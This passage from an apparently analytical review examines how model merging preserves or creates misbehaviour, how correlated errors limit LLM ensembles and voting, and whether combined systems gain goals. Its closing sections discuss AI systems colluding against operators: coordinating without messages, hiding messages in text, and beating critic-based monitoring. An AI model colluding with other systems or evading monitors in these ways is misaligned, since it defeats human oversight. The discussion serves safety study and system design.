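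The narrow behaviour that the models had been trained on survived merging better than the broad misbehaviour. At λ = 0.4, the Qwen medical model kept 10 per cent of its broad misbehaviour but 37 per cent of its bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two at 28 combinations of model and mixing weight, and the narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 and significantly worse in none. Someone who merges a suspect model with a good one and then asks the merged model general questions may therefore conclude that it is safe when it still gives dangerous medical advice.

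Zhou and Rodolà traced the difference to redundancy. When they kept a random 60 per cent of an adapter's changes and deleted the rest, 20 to 30 per cent of the narrow behaviour remained, but never more than about 10 per cent of the broad misbehaviour. The adapter seems to store the narrow behaviour in more than one place.

The matched sizes make these results easier to compare but less like ordinary practice. At natural scale, one strongly aligned partner with a share of only 10 per cent removed both kinds of misbehaviour. The merging method also mattered, unlike in Ma and colleagues' experiment. In one comparison at λ = 0.1, plain averaging kept 85 per cent of the Qwen medical model's broad misbehaviour, while TIES kept 48 per cent. These results all come from merging adapters, and merging every weight of a model might give different curves.

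As a rough rule, these experiments suggest that merging preserves what all members learned and tends to dilute what only one learned. But a trait from a single member can dominate if its weight changes are large, as the refusals did in Choudhary and colleagues' merges, or if someone designed it to survive merging. A skill that one member has can also vanish far faster than that member's share of the merge would suggest.

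### What appears only in the merge

A merged model can fail in ways that none of its members do. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found that certain combinations of specialist models perform terribly after merging, regardless of the merging method. Measures of conflict between the members' weights barely predicted which combinations would collapse. Incompatibility between the members' internal representations was a better predictor, so a builder can't screen for the problem by comparing weights alone.

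Merging seems less likely to produce useful abilities that the original models lack. Zhou and Rodolà also studied models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. One had trained on a classification task, a second on questions about hidden instructions, and a third on both. When asked for a secret word that the model being examined had been trained to conceal, the third was right 23.7 per cent of the time. Neither of the first two exceeded 9.5 per cent, and no merge of them exceeded 12.6 per cent. Most of the changes that joint training made to the third model's weights lay in directions that no weighted combination of the other two could reach.

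Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging cannot create an ability of this kind. Their evidence is strong for these models, but the two-weight network with members (2, 0) and (0, 1) shows that the conclusion doesn't hold in general. Harmful behaviour can also appear in a merged model, at least when somebody arranges it. Across nine language models and four merging methods, *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that merges of models that looked safe individually gave harmful responses up to 85.4 per cent of the time. There is no evidence that anything so extreme happens by accident. But a builder who downloads members from strangers can't rely on testing each one, and also has to test the merged model, including on the narrow subjects its members were trained on.

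## Measurements of shared errors among language models

A merged model gives one answer, so its operator can't tell whether the original models would have disagreed. An operator who keeps several language models separate can take a vote among them or have the system abstain when they differ. Both precautions work best if the models make different mistakes. Software engineers once assumed that programs written by different people would contain different mistakes, and an experiment in the 1980s tested that assumption.

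### A precedent from software

N-version programming is meant to protect a system from programming errors by running several versions of a program in parallel. Different programmers write the versions separately from the same specification, and a voter picks the majority output. The idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). It stayed mostly within safety-critical engineering because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Language models have made extra versions cheap, so people are now trying it again.

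In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 separately written versions of one program failed independently, and rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Jack Ganssle, an embedded-systems engineer, reports that each version went through a million automated tests and that many failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs.

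A million tests can settle whether two versions fail independently. If each fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both should fail together about once in a million tests. Even ten joint failures would be hard to attribute to chance.

The experiment covered only one program, and its conclusion came with many caveats. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work. The result means that an engineer can't simply multiply the versions' failure rates to get the chance that they all fail, though extra versions may still be useful.

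For very reliable software, measuring how often versions fail together is impractical. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability. If two versions each fail once in 10 million runs, independence predicts one joint failure in 100 trillion. Language models make mistakes far more often, so their shared errors are much easier to count.

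### How to measure shared error

How often two models give the same answer, the obvious measure of their similarity, mostly reflects their accuracy. On questions with four options, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on about 81 per cent of questions even if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each right half the time would agree on only 33 per cent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by counting only the questions that both models get wrong. If two models are both wrong on 200 questions and pick the same wrong answer on 120 of them, their agreement rate is 60 per cent. A four-option question has three wrong answers, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time.

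This rate leaves out how often two models fail on the same questions, which the error correlations in earlier sections measure. The outcome of a vote depends on both. If three of five models fail on a question and the other two are correct, the correct answer wins with two votes when the three wrong answers all differ, but loses when they are the same.

Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed another measure, CAPA. Like the agreement rate, it corrects for accuracy and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also accounts for agreement on right answers and the probability each model gives to every option. Suppose one model gives option B 51 per cent and option C 49 per cent, while another gives them 49 and 51. The models choose different answers, but their probabilities are nearly identical, and only a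 measure that uses those probabilities can show this similarity. CAPA is therefore more informative when the probabilities are available.

### Shared errors in hundreds of models

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. Both use multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so the chance rate is lower there than on Helm. The last three rows of the table are regression estimates of the change in the agreement rate associated with each feature.

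| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs of models above the chance rate | 100% | 97.5% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation above average in accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

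The two averages are closer after adjusting for chance. Agreement between models was 34 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement on Hugging Face, and 40 per cent on Helm.

Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. An operator who added both to an ensemble, thinking they were two separate members, would effectively have added only one.

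Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. These findings raise the concern that better models may not make better ensembles, but part of the effect may come from the questions. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so the questions they both miss may have an especially tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key would also increase measured agreement, because two models that both gave the right answer would count as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for how hard a question is or how close a wrong answer is to the right one.

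In their third data set, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. A model's error was its rating minus a person's rating. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates the correlation between the models' own mistakes, because if the person misjudged a résumé, that misjudgement enters every model's error.

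Shared errors also distort the results when one language model is used as a judge to mark another's answers, as is common. The judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated models that were more accurate.

In a simulated job market, shared errors repeatedly affected the same applicants. Each of 20 employers interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the rankings were random and unrelated, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. The figure was about 20 per cent when each employer used a randomly chosen language model, and would be 75 per cent if all 20 employers used the same model. Some applicants in that 20 per cent may have been a poor fit for the job, so their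 exclusion was not necessarily a mistake.

### What voting gains

The simplest vote, called self-consistency, uses only one model. A developer asks it the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and takes the most common final answer. As with Breiman's bagged trees, a large vote nearly always returns the answer that the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. In cross-model voting, the developer asks several different models once each, hoping that they don't all tend to give the same wrong answer.

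*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared self-consistency with a cross-model vote. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem. Self-consistency returned the most common answer among them. For the cross-model vote, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 solved each problem without seeing the candidates, and the system returned the candidate that matched most of their answers.

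| | Self-consistency | Cross-model vote | At least one candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

AIME 2024 is a small test, so the gain of 20 points amounts to six problems. Some of the gain may come from the other models being better at these problems than Qwen, rather than from their making different mistakes. To separate the two effects, Liu compared mixed panels with panels of repeated answers from each of the same models, so that the average accuracy was equal. Mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024. On GPQA and the 2025 AIME problems, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6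 points, so the benefit of mixing models is uncertain on those tests.

Self-consistency, which takes a vote among repeated samples from one model, stopped improving after about eight samples, and with 32 samples it reached 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024. A vote among four models, with one answer each, reached 70 per cent. Removing either Qwen or DeepSeek from that panel raised its accuracy to about 77 per cent, and Liu concedes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

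In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models whose accuracy varied widely, from 57.7 to 90.5 per cent. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, less than the best model alone. The researchers conclude that majority voting doesn't help.

The majority vote was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. Shared errors still lowered its accuracy considerably. If 15 models with an average accuracy of 75 per cent erred independently, their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

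At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group "knows" the answers but that no rule can extract them without supervision. The figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. The claim that no rule can extract the answers is also weakly supported, because they tested only majority voting.

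They report that, when models failed on a question, 87 per cent of them on average chose the same wrong option. This figure can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models guessing at random would average 67 per cent, and a single failing model would count as 100 per cent.

Some of the shared failures came from the questions themselves, so choosing different ensemble members would not fix them. Of the ten hardest questions, two were about a document the models had not received, one depended on a recent court ruling, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

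### Numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so averaging should be more likely to help than voting. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 copies of one model.

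Error was measured in powers of ten, and a team's answers were combined by taking their geometric mean. Suppose the true value is 1 million and three samples give 60, 100 and 170 million. Their geometric mean is about 100 million, which is still 100 times too high. Averaging removes the scatter around 100 million but does not correct the error the samples share.

For a team of N samples, the expected squared error over all the questions is

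μ² + A + B/N

Here μ is the model's overall bias, and A measures how much its typical error varies from question to question. B measures how much repeated answers to the same question vary, and only B shrinks as the team grows. For the median model, A made up 90.6 per cent of A + B.

Combining 30 samples from the same model reduced the error of a single answer by only 1.7 per cent for the median model, and by 5.4 per cent at most. If the samples had been centred on the truth for each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent. The actual reduction was small because the model's typical answer to each question was usually far from the truth, even though the samples erred independently around it.

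All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover near 2 million. That tendency explained only about 17 per cent of A. After removing it, different models' errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, so the models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. The cause could be similar training text or something about the questions. Removing the 5.5 per cent of questions that looked suspect changed the shared error very little, so mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause.

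A team mixing five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 per cent less error than teams made of copies of each model, but it was not reliably better than a team of copies of the best one. None of the 4,928 possible mixtures significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

Averaging worked much better on one small set of questions about counting objects in containers, where combining 30 copies of gpt-oss-20b cut the error by 21.7 per cent. Repeated answers varied more on this set, so averaging could remove more of the error. The models tested were small and medium-sized, with their reasoning modes switched off, and the results could be different for the strongest current systems.

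### Agreement as a reason to trust an answer

An ensemble that is no more accurate than its best member may still be useful if agreement among its models shows which answers to trust. Liu measured this with panels of four models from different developers. For HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, two programs counted as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on a shared set of test inputs.

| | Accuracy on all problems | Share with unanimous agreement | Accuracy when unanimous |
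|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85% | 99.5% |
| HumanEval+ | 90.9% | 90% | 95.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53% | 92.5% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48% | 70.2% |

If the system abstained whenever the four models disagreed, it would still answer 85 per cent of the problems on MATH-500, and about one in 200 of those answers would be wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the same policy would produce a wrong answer three times in ten.

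The programming result is closest to Knight and Leveson's experiment. The panel's chosen program failed on about 15 of the 164 problems, and on seven of those, all four models' programs behaved identically. Comparing the programs would therefore have missed nearly half the failures.

How much agreement proves depends on a ratio: how often all the models agree on the right answer, divided by how often they agree on the same wrong one. On MATH-500 the ratio was about 200 to 1, and on MMLU-Pro about 2.4 to 1. Liu gives a formula for the second rate:

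chance that all M models give the same wrong answer = s^M × chance that all M are wrong

Here s is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. The formula assumes that question difficulty follows a beta distribution matched to the models' average accuracy and error correlation. Four models that are right 80 per cent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.47, would all be wrong on 6.4 per cent of questions, compared with 0.16 per cent if their errors were independent. They would all give the same wrong answer on 0.4 per cent of questions if s is 0.5, and on 4.2 per cent if s is 0.9.

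Agreement among models is good evidence that an answer is correct when the models are usually right about that kind of question and there are many possible wrong answers, none of them especially likely. This is often true of long calculations with a numerical answer. Agreement is weaker evidence when a common misconception or a standard shortcut leads to one particular wrong answer.

Tempting wrong options, and perhaps grading errors, explain shared wrong answers on MMLU-Pro better than its ten-option format, which Liu suggests forces wrong answers to coincide. Four models choosing at random among the nine wrong options would all pick the same one only once in 729 times. At least one of Qwen's twelve candidate answers was marked right on only 48.9 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions, whereas twelve random guesses would include a right answer about 72 per cent of the time.

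The GPQA figure has a similar problem. It is based on 26 unanimous answers, six of which were marked wrong. Liu found that two of the six were correct answers in an unexpected format. In a third, the models gave an enthalpy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. The other three look more like real shared mistakes. In one of them, all four models calculated that a particle would make 2,500 revolutions, when the right number was 3,536. Agreement among these models may therefore be somewhat more reliable than the table suggests.

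Results were less favourable for the medical question-answering system mentioned earlier, partly because its eight answers all came from one small model. Its unanimous votes were wrong 13.4 per cent of the time on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, 22.3 per cent on another medical set, and 79.0 per cent on expert-level questions, where the system did little better than guessing overall.

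When the eight answers differed, the system searched for evidence and answered again until they matched. Agreement that took longer to reach was less reliable, and by the fourth round 58.2 per cent of the agreed answers on MedQA were wrong. The model had instructions to move towards more certain answers, which would push its answers to agree whether or not they were correct. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar effect when they let copies of a model read one another's estimates. The spread of the estimates fell by 93 per cent, but the shared error on each question stayed the same.

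One can test a unanimous answer by looking for evidence against it. Wang and colleagues had their system retrieve documents that might support a different answer, then asked the model again. The model changed 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of its wrong unanimous answers, depending on the question set, and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of its right ones. Without the documents, an instruction to argue the other side changed no answers, so the documents caused the changes.

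A changed answer is a reason to check the original but does not show that it was wrong. At the low end of both ranges, 14 of MedQA's 100 wrong unanimous answers would change, but so would 21 of the 646 right ones. Wang and colleagues combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, and used questions with known answers to set the threshold at which the system should abstain. With a target error rate of at most 15 per cent, the system answered 55 per cent of the unanimous questions and got 9.0 per cent of those wrong. The limit on the error rate is guaranteed only if later questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

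Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises organisations to treat unanimous agreement in ambiguous or unfamiliar situations as a possible warning sign. This advice does not apply everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, disagreement was a much stronger warning, as Liu's panel was right 70 per cent of the time when unanimous and about 23 per cent of the time otherwise. Liu also used agreement to save computing, by asking two models first and consulting the other two only if the first two disagreed. This matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 model calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA.

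### What might lower the correlation

Error correlation showed its largest measured drop when answers from different models replaced repeated samples from one model. In Liu's experiments, the average correlation fell from 0.68 to about 0.5. In the Fermi problems, the correlation between the errors of two answers fell from 0.91 to 0.59.

Choosing models from different developers seems to help less. Liu reports an average correlation of 0.52 for three Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different developers, but both averages are 0.49 without the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On three of the five benchmarks, the models from different developers had the higher correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič couldn't distinguish models of the same family from others by their shared errors. Kim and colleagues, who studied many more models, found that sharing a developer had a modest effect.

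Manrique and colleagues also found that models grouped by ability rather than by developer. But they counted all matching answers, and two accurate models will match on most questions because both are right.

None of these experiments varied the training data directly. Separate pretraining made Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models less alike, so different data might also make language models less alike. But models from different companies are already pretrained separately, and their errors still overlap a good deal.

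Changing the prompt or the amount of randomness is easier but has done little to reduce error so far. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a mixed team a different template for breaking down the problem. This reduced error by 4.6 per cent, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for having tested six changes. Raising the randomness of the models' word choices made repeated answers vary about four times as much but changed the team's error by about 1 per cent at most.

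Low correlation between members' errors also helps little if the members are weak. Among mixed teams of five in the Fermi experiment, the team's error correlated at 0.98 with the members' average error and at only −0.10 with the similarity of their errors. Kim and colleagues' simulated employers likewise hired better applicants with the latest model from each company than with randomly chosen models, although the latest models' errors were more alike. An operator would usually do better to choose members for accuracy first and use variety to decide between models of similar quality.

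Gradient Institute recommends adding checks of a different kind, such as human review or fixed rules. This is sensible if the check covers the part of the task where the models share errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors in an estimate and let a program multiply them. The share of answers that were off by more than 100-fold rose from 51.5 to 66.9 per cent, because the mistakes were mostly in the factors rather than the arithmetic.

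## Arguments about whether a combination can have goals its members lack

Several language models can make the same mistake without any of them having a goal. A system with a goal poses a different kind of risk, because it tries another route to the same outcome when the first is blocked. Combining models can preserve goals the members share, cancel goals on which they differ, or create goals that none of them has. These effects are easy to confuse, and whether each one occurs depends on the members and the aggregation rule.

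### Shared, conflicting and new goals

A combination keeps a goal that some of its members share only if enough members have it and the combining rule adds up their support even when they propose different ways of reaching it. Suppose five programs choose a supplier for a company, and a flaw in training has left three of them favouring one firm, Acme. Those three score every Acme contract at 10 and everything else at zero. The other two give 10 to the best offer from a rival firm and zero to Acme. Acme's contracts then average 6 and the rival offer averages 4, so a combination that averages scores still favours Acme. But if each program votes for a single contract, the three may pick three different Acme contracts, in which case the rival offer wins with two votes.

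Averaging cancels out differing goals only if no single action can serve them all. Suppose three programs score offers on value, but each adds 6 points for a different firm. Each offer comes from only one firm, so averaging reduces each bonus to 2 points, and a fourth firm wins if its offer is more than 2 points better value. Now suppose instead that one program adds 6 points for long contracts, another for weekend delivery and the third for green packaging. A single offer can have all three features and keep an average bonus of 6 points, so it beats a plain offer that is 5 points better value.

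Creation doesn't depend on the members' goals, so a builder can't rule it out by testing members one at a time. It requires a procedure that consistently steers the combined output in a direction no member would have taken alone. Whether that direction counts as a goal depends partly on the definition. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Christian List (2021), sets three conditions for an intentional agent: it represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on the two together. The paper also discusses Daniel Dennett's test, under which something is an agent if treating it as one is a good way to predict what it does.

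### Averaging values and voting on actions

What the members contribute matters as much as what they want. Here three members score three offers.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Second member | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Third member | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.0 |

A system that picks the offer with the highest average score picks C. It behaves like a single maximiser, because each offer has one average and so the system's preferences can't form a cycle. It may still maximise something that no member would. If every member scored a fourth offer at 7, the system would pick that offer, although each member scores some other offer at 10. The result also depends on the members' scales. If the first member multiplied its scores by ten, the averages would rank A first and C last, reversing the original order.

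If the same members vote on two offers at a time, A beats B because the first and third members prefer it. B beats C with the votes of the first and second, and C beats A with the votes of the second and third. The majority therefore has no consistent ranking, even though each member does. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the same marquis who published the jury theorem.

A cycle can leave the system worse off even when each switch benefits most members. Suppose the system holds A and loses one point with every switch. One majority votes to switch to C, another to switch to B, and a third to switch back to A. The system then holds A again, with three fewer points.

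Whoever sets the order of the votes can also choose the winner. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, the result is C. If B faces C first, the result is A, and if C faces A first, the result is B. No ranking of the offers explains these choices, so the vote has no goal of its own. But a malign member that sets the order could decide the result of a vote among honest members.

If three members ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6 per cent, would produce a cycle. Members with similar training probably disagree less than they would if they ranked at random, so cycles among them should be rarer.

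### The discursive dilemma

Voting on connected questions can give a group a view that all its members reject. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each worker supports the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

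| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | yes | no | yes | no |
| Second worker | no | yes | yes | no |
| Third worker | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three members oppose the sacrifice, yet a majority accepts each of the reasons for it. If the group votes on the reasons and derives the conclusion, it adopts a policy that no member supports. An ensemble of language models could do the same if the models voted on each step of an argument and a program derived the conclusion. The group must either contradict itself by following the majority on every question or overrule the majority on at least one question to stay consistent.

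The problem also affects rules other than majority voting. List and Pettit considered rules that accept any combination of consistent individual views, give every member equal weight, and decide every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone. They proved that no such rule can always give the group a set of judgments that is complete, consistent, and includes everything it implies. The problem comes from the connections between propositions. Their later paper, also called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), cites Kenneth May's proof that, for a single choice between two options, majority voting is the only rule that meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

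Most of the practical solutions that List and Pettit describe always give the group a set of views that at least one member holds. If the group appoints one member to decide, it adopts that member's views. If the members can be lined up so that every proposition has all its supporters on one side and all its opponents on the other, an odd-sized group that votes by majority adopts the views of the member in the middle.

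A third way out is to require a larger majority. With k propositions, the group accepts one only if more than (k − 1)/k of the members do. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any one accepted proposition, so all the rejecters together are fewer than the whole group, and at least one member accepts everything the group accepts. The three workers have four questions, so they would need more than three-quarters, which means unanimity. They would reject the sacrifice and leave the other three questions open. The consensus algorithms described earlier have a similar drawback, since they sometimes abstain.

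The remaining procedure is for the group to vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. This keeps the group consistent and produces an answer, but the group can end up with a view that no member holds. To avoid this, a builder can compare the derived conclusion with the members' direct votes on it and have the system abstain if they differ.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with purposes will face the dilemma and has to keep itself consistent as a group. One of List and Pettit's examples is a political party that votes for lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. If the party stands by its record, the earlier votes may commit it to cuts that most members oppose. Pettit concludes that groups that keep themselves consistent in this way are agents with minds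 of their own. List adds that acting together isn't enough to make a group an agent. When workers go on strike, their individual goals explain what happens, so the explanation doesn't need a group agent.

Others think the dilemma supports a weaker conclusion. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tested the idea on court precedent and found no discontinuity between groups' attitudes and their members' attitudes. It treats the dilemma as a problem of institutional design, since we expect people to be consistent and majority procedures may not be. That seems right for a single vote. A verdict that nobody supports is not yet a goal, because nothing makes the group look for another way to achieve it. The party is closer to having a goal because its record constrains what it does next.

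### How selection adds a goal

The step that chooses among outputs can also introduce a goal. In best-of-n selection, the generator writes the same kinds of answer regardless of which one is selected, and the scorer only assigns numbers. The combined system is still an optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define the term.

The search is stronger when there are more answers to choose from. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a kind of flattery that the scorer rates above everything else. The highest-scoring of 100 answers contains it about 10 per cent of the time, the highest of 1,000 about 63 per cent, and the highest of 5,000 more than 99 per cent, although the generator produces flattery at the same rate throughout. If the scorer rated bluntness highest instead, the system would select blunt answers from the same generator, so it follows the score as circumstances change. Overoptimisation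 occurs when this selection pressure acts on a score that contains errors. Averaging several scorers changes which answers the search favours but does not remove the search.

Selection can only return what the generator proposes, but memory and feedback make it far more effective. If a system guesses a ten-digit code at random, 100 guesses give it one chance in 100 million of finding it. If it keeps its best guess, changes one digit at a time and learns after each guess how many digits are right, it can always find the code in fewer than 100 guesses.

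### What a fixed average lacks

By contrast, a formula that averages five forecasts of tomorrow's rainfall meets List's first condition, because the average represents how things are, but it has no preference about the weather and no means of acting. It stores nothing from one day to the next and receives no information about what people did with its forecasts. A forecast may keep people at home, but that effect played no part in how the formula calculated it.

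A builder could make the system goal-directed by adding the parts it lacks. With a way to choose actions, it could compare several gate settings for a reservoir and use the one with the best predicted water level. With feedback, it could measure the level and try another setting if the first one failed. With memory, it could follow a plan lasting several days. The easiest way to predict its behavior would then be to ask which actions bring the reservoir to the desired level, so it would pass Dennett's test.

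Someone may add these parts without noticing. If a company retrains a news recommender every week on what readers clicked, the retraining adds feedback and memory, even if the recommender only averages five predictions. Choosing the articles with the highest predicted clicks adds selection.

A fixed average is also reassuring only about new goals. If all five members were mesa-optimisers (trained models that search for ways to serve an objective of their own) with the same objective, averaging could preserve it. It is also not always obvious whether a system has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap can be described as maximising something, namely behaving like a bottle cap. They expect systems that search to have more coherent objectives than that, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

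### Drexler's case that diverse systems need not collude

Members that do have goals might cooperate against the operator. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that such cooperation isn't inevitable, even among systems far more capable than people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates his argument and contrasts conditions that help collusion with conditions that disrupt it.

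| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | Collusion fails if one refuses |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives |
| Any two systems can communicate | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe |
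| All the systems know these circumstances | The systems lack this knowledge |

Drexler argues that builders already have practical reasons to prefer the right-hand column. Competing systems produce better proposals, and varied critics catch more mistakes. A fixed model that starts fresh on each problem gives more stable results. Training for one task can often leave out information about the wider situation. For a large project, he suggests that some models compete to propose plans, people choose a plan with advice from other models, specialised agents carry out the steps, and separate systems check the work.

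A group of untrustworthy critics can be much safer than any one of them. Suppose a deception fails if a single critic reports it, and each critic does so 20 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all stay silent is about 11 per cent with ten critics and 1 per cent with twenty. If they always decide alike, it is 80 per cent however many there are.

Copies of one model therefore need particular care. An operator can treat them as a single source of information and withhold a shared clock, which makes it harder for them to time joint actions. The operator can also rerun a copy from a saved state with altered questions to check whether its account changes.

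Drexler claims that some arrangements can prevent collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. Even if he is right, developers may not build the arrangements that work. They now deploy many models on the open internet and train them on much of the same text, which makes it difficult to limit the models' communication and knowledge.

### The case for coordination without messages

The usual objection is that systems much cleverer than people will cooperate if they all gain from it, whatever obstacles people set up. Their goals can differ, as long as cooperation serves each goal better than conflict. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* explains how they might cooperate without communicating. In any situation, some action best serves a given goal, so systems that become better at finding that action should come to reason alike. Each can then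 predict the others by examining its own reasoning. If it concludes that joining a conspiracy is best, it can expect the others to conclude the same. People are left out because they can't predict such systems or behave predictably enough in return.

The essay compares this to two suspects who know each other well. They may invent the same alibi even when questioned separately, and a third suspect whom they hardly know then looks like the liar for telling a different story.

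A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Two isolated systems each choose whether to report the other's bad advice. If both stay silent, each gains 3. If only one reports, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. If both report, each gains 1. A system that treats the other's choice as fixed does better by reporting, whatever the other does. But suppose it treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, and expects the two to match with probability m. Its expected gains are then

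silence: 3m

reporting: m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 3m

Silence is better if m is above 2/3. Increasing the reward for a lone reporter from 4 to 7 raises the threshold to 7/9. With perfect copies, m is 1 and there is never a lone reporter, so that reward has no effect. The operator would then have to make joint reporting worth more than joint silence, which may be impossible if successful collusion would give the systems far more than the operator can offer.

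The essay also gives a weaker version of the argument that doesn't need this decision theory. Rival colonial powers often divided territory at the inhabitants' expense because the powers could negotiate far more quickly and easily with each other than with the inhabitants. Advanced AI systems might likewise bargain with one another faster than with people, perhaps through messages hidden in ordinary text. Drexler's limits on communication address this version more directly than the version in which systems coordinate without communicating.

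One objection, made in a reply to the essay, is that misaligned systems would also be one another's rivals, and that partly aligned ones could form a coalition with people. Such a coalition is possible, but only if some systems are partly aligned and the others are not much stronger.

*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* responds to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board. It argues that developers train agents to work together on coding projects too large for one agent, and that unwanted cooperation takes much the same skills. The essay uses its title as its definition of collusion. One reader objected that collusion is a secret agreement, which would give trainers something more specific to discourage. Someone replied that the agents on the message board rarely tried to hide from people, so a definition based on secrecy would not cover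 the incident.

### What would count against each side

Drexler's argument assumes that builders can make systems differ in ways that matter, control what the systems learn about one another, and recognise a truthful report. The measurements of shared errors weaken the first assumption, since even models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer. They don't refute it, because two models can share a misconception about chemistry and still differ on whether to expose a deception.

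Drexler's argument would be weaker if separately trained models concealed one another's faults more often than independent choices would predict, even when they couldn't communicate and any one model would gain by reporting the others. The evidence against it would be stronger if adding critics with different training or opposed objectives made little difference, or if concealment became more common as models became more capable.

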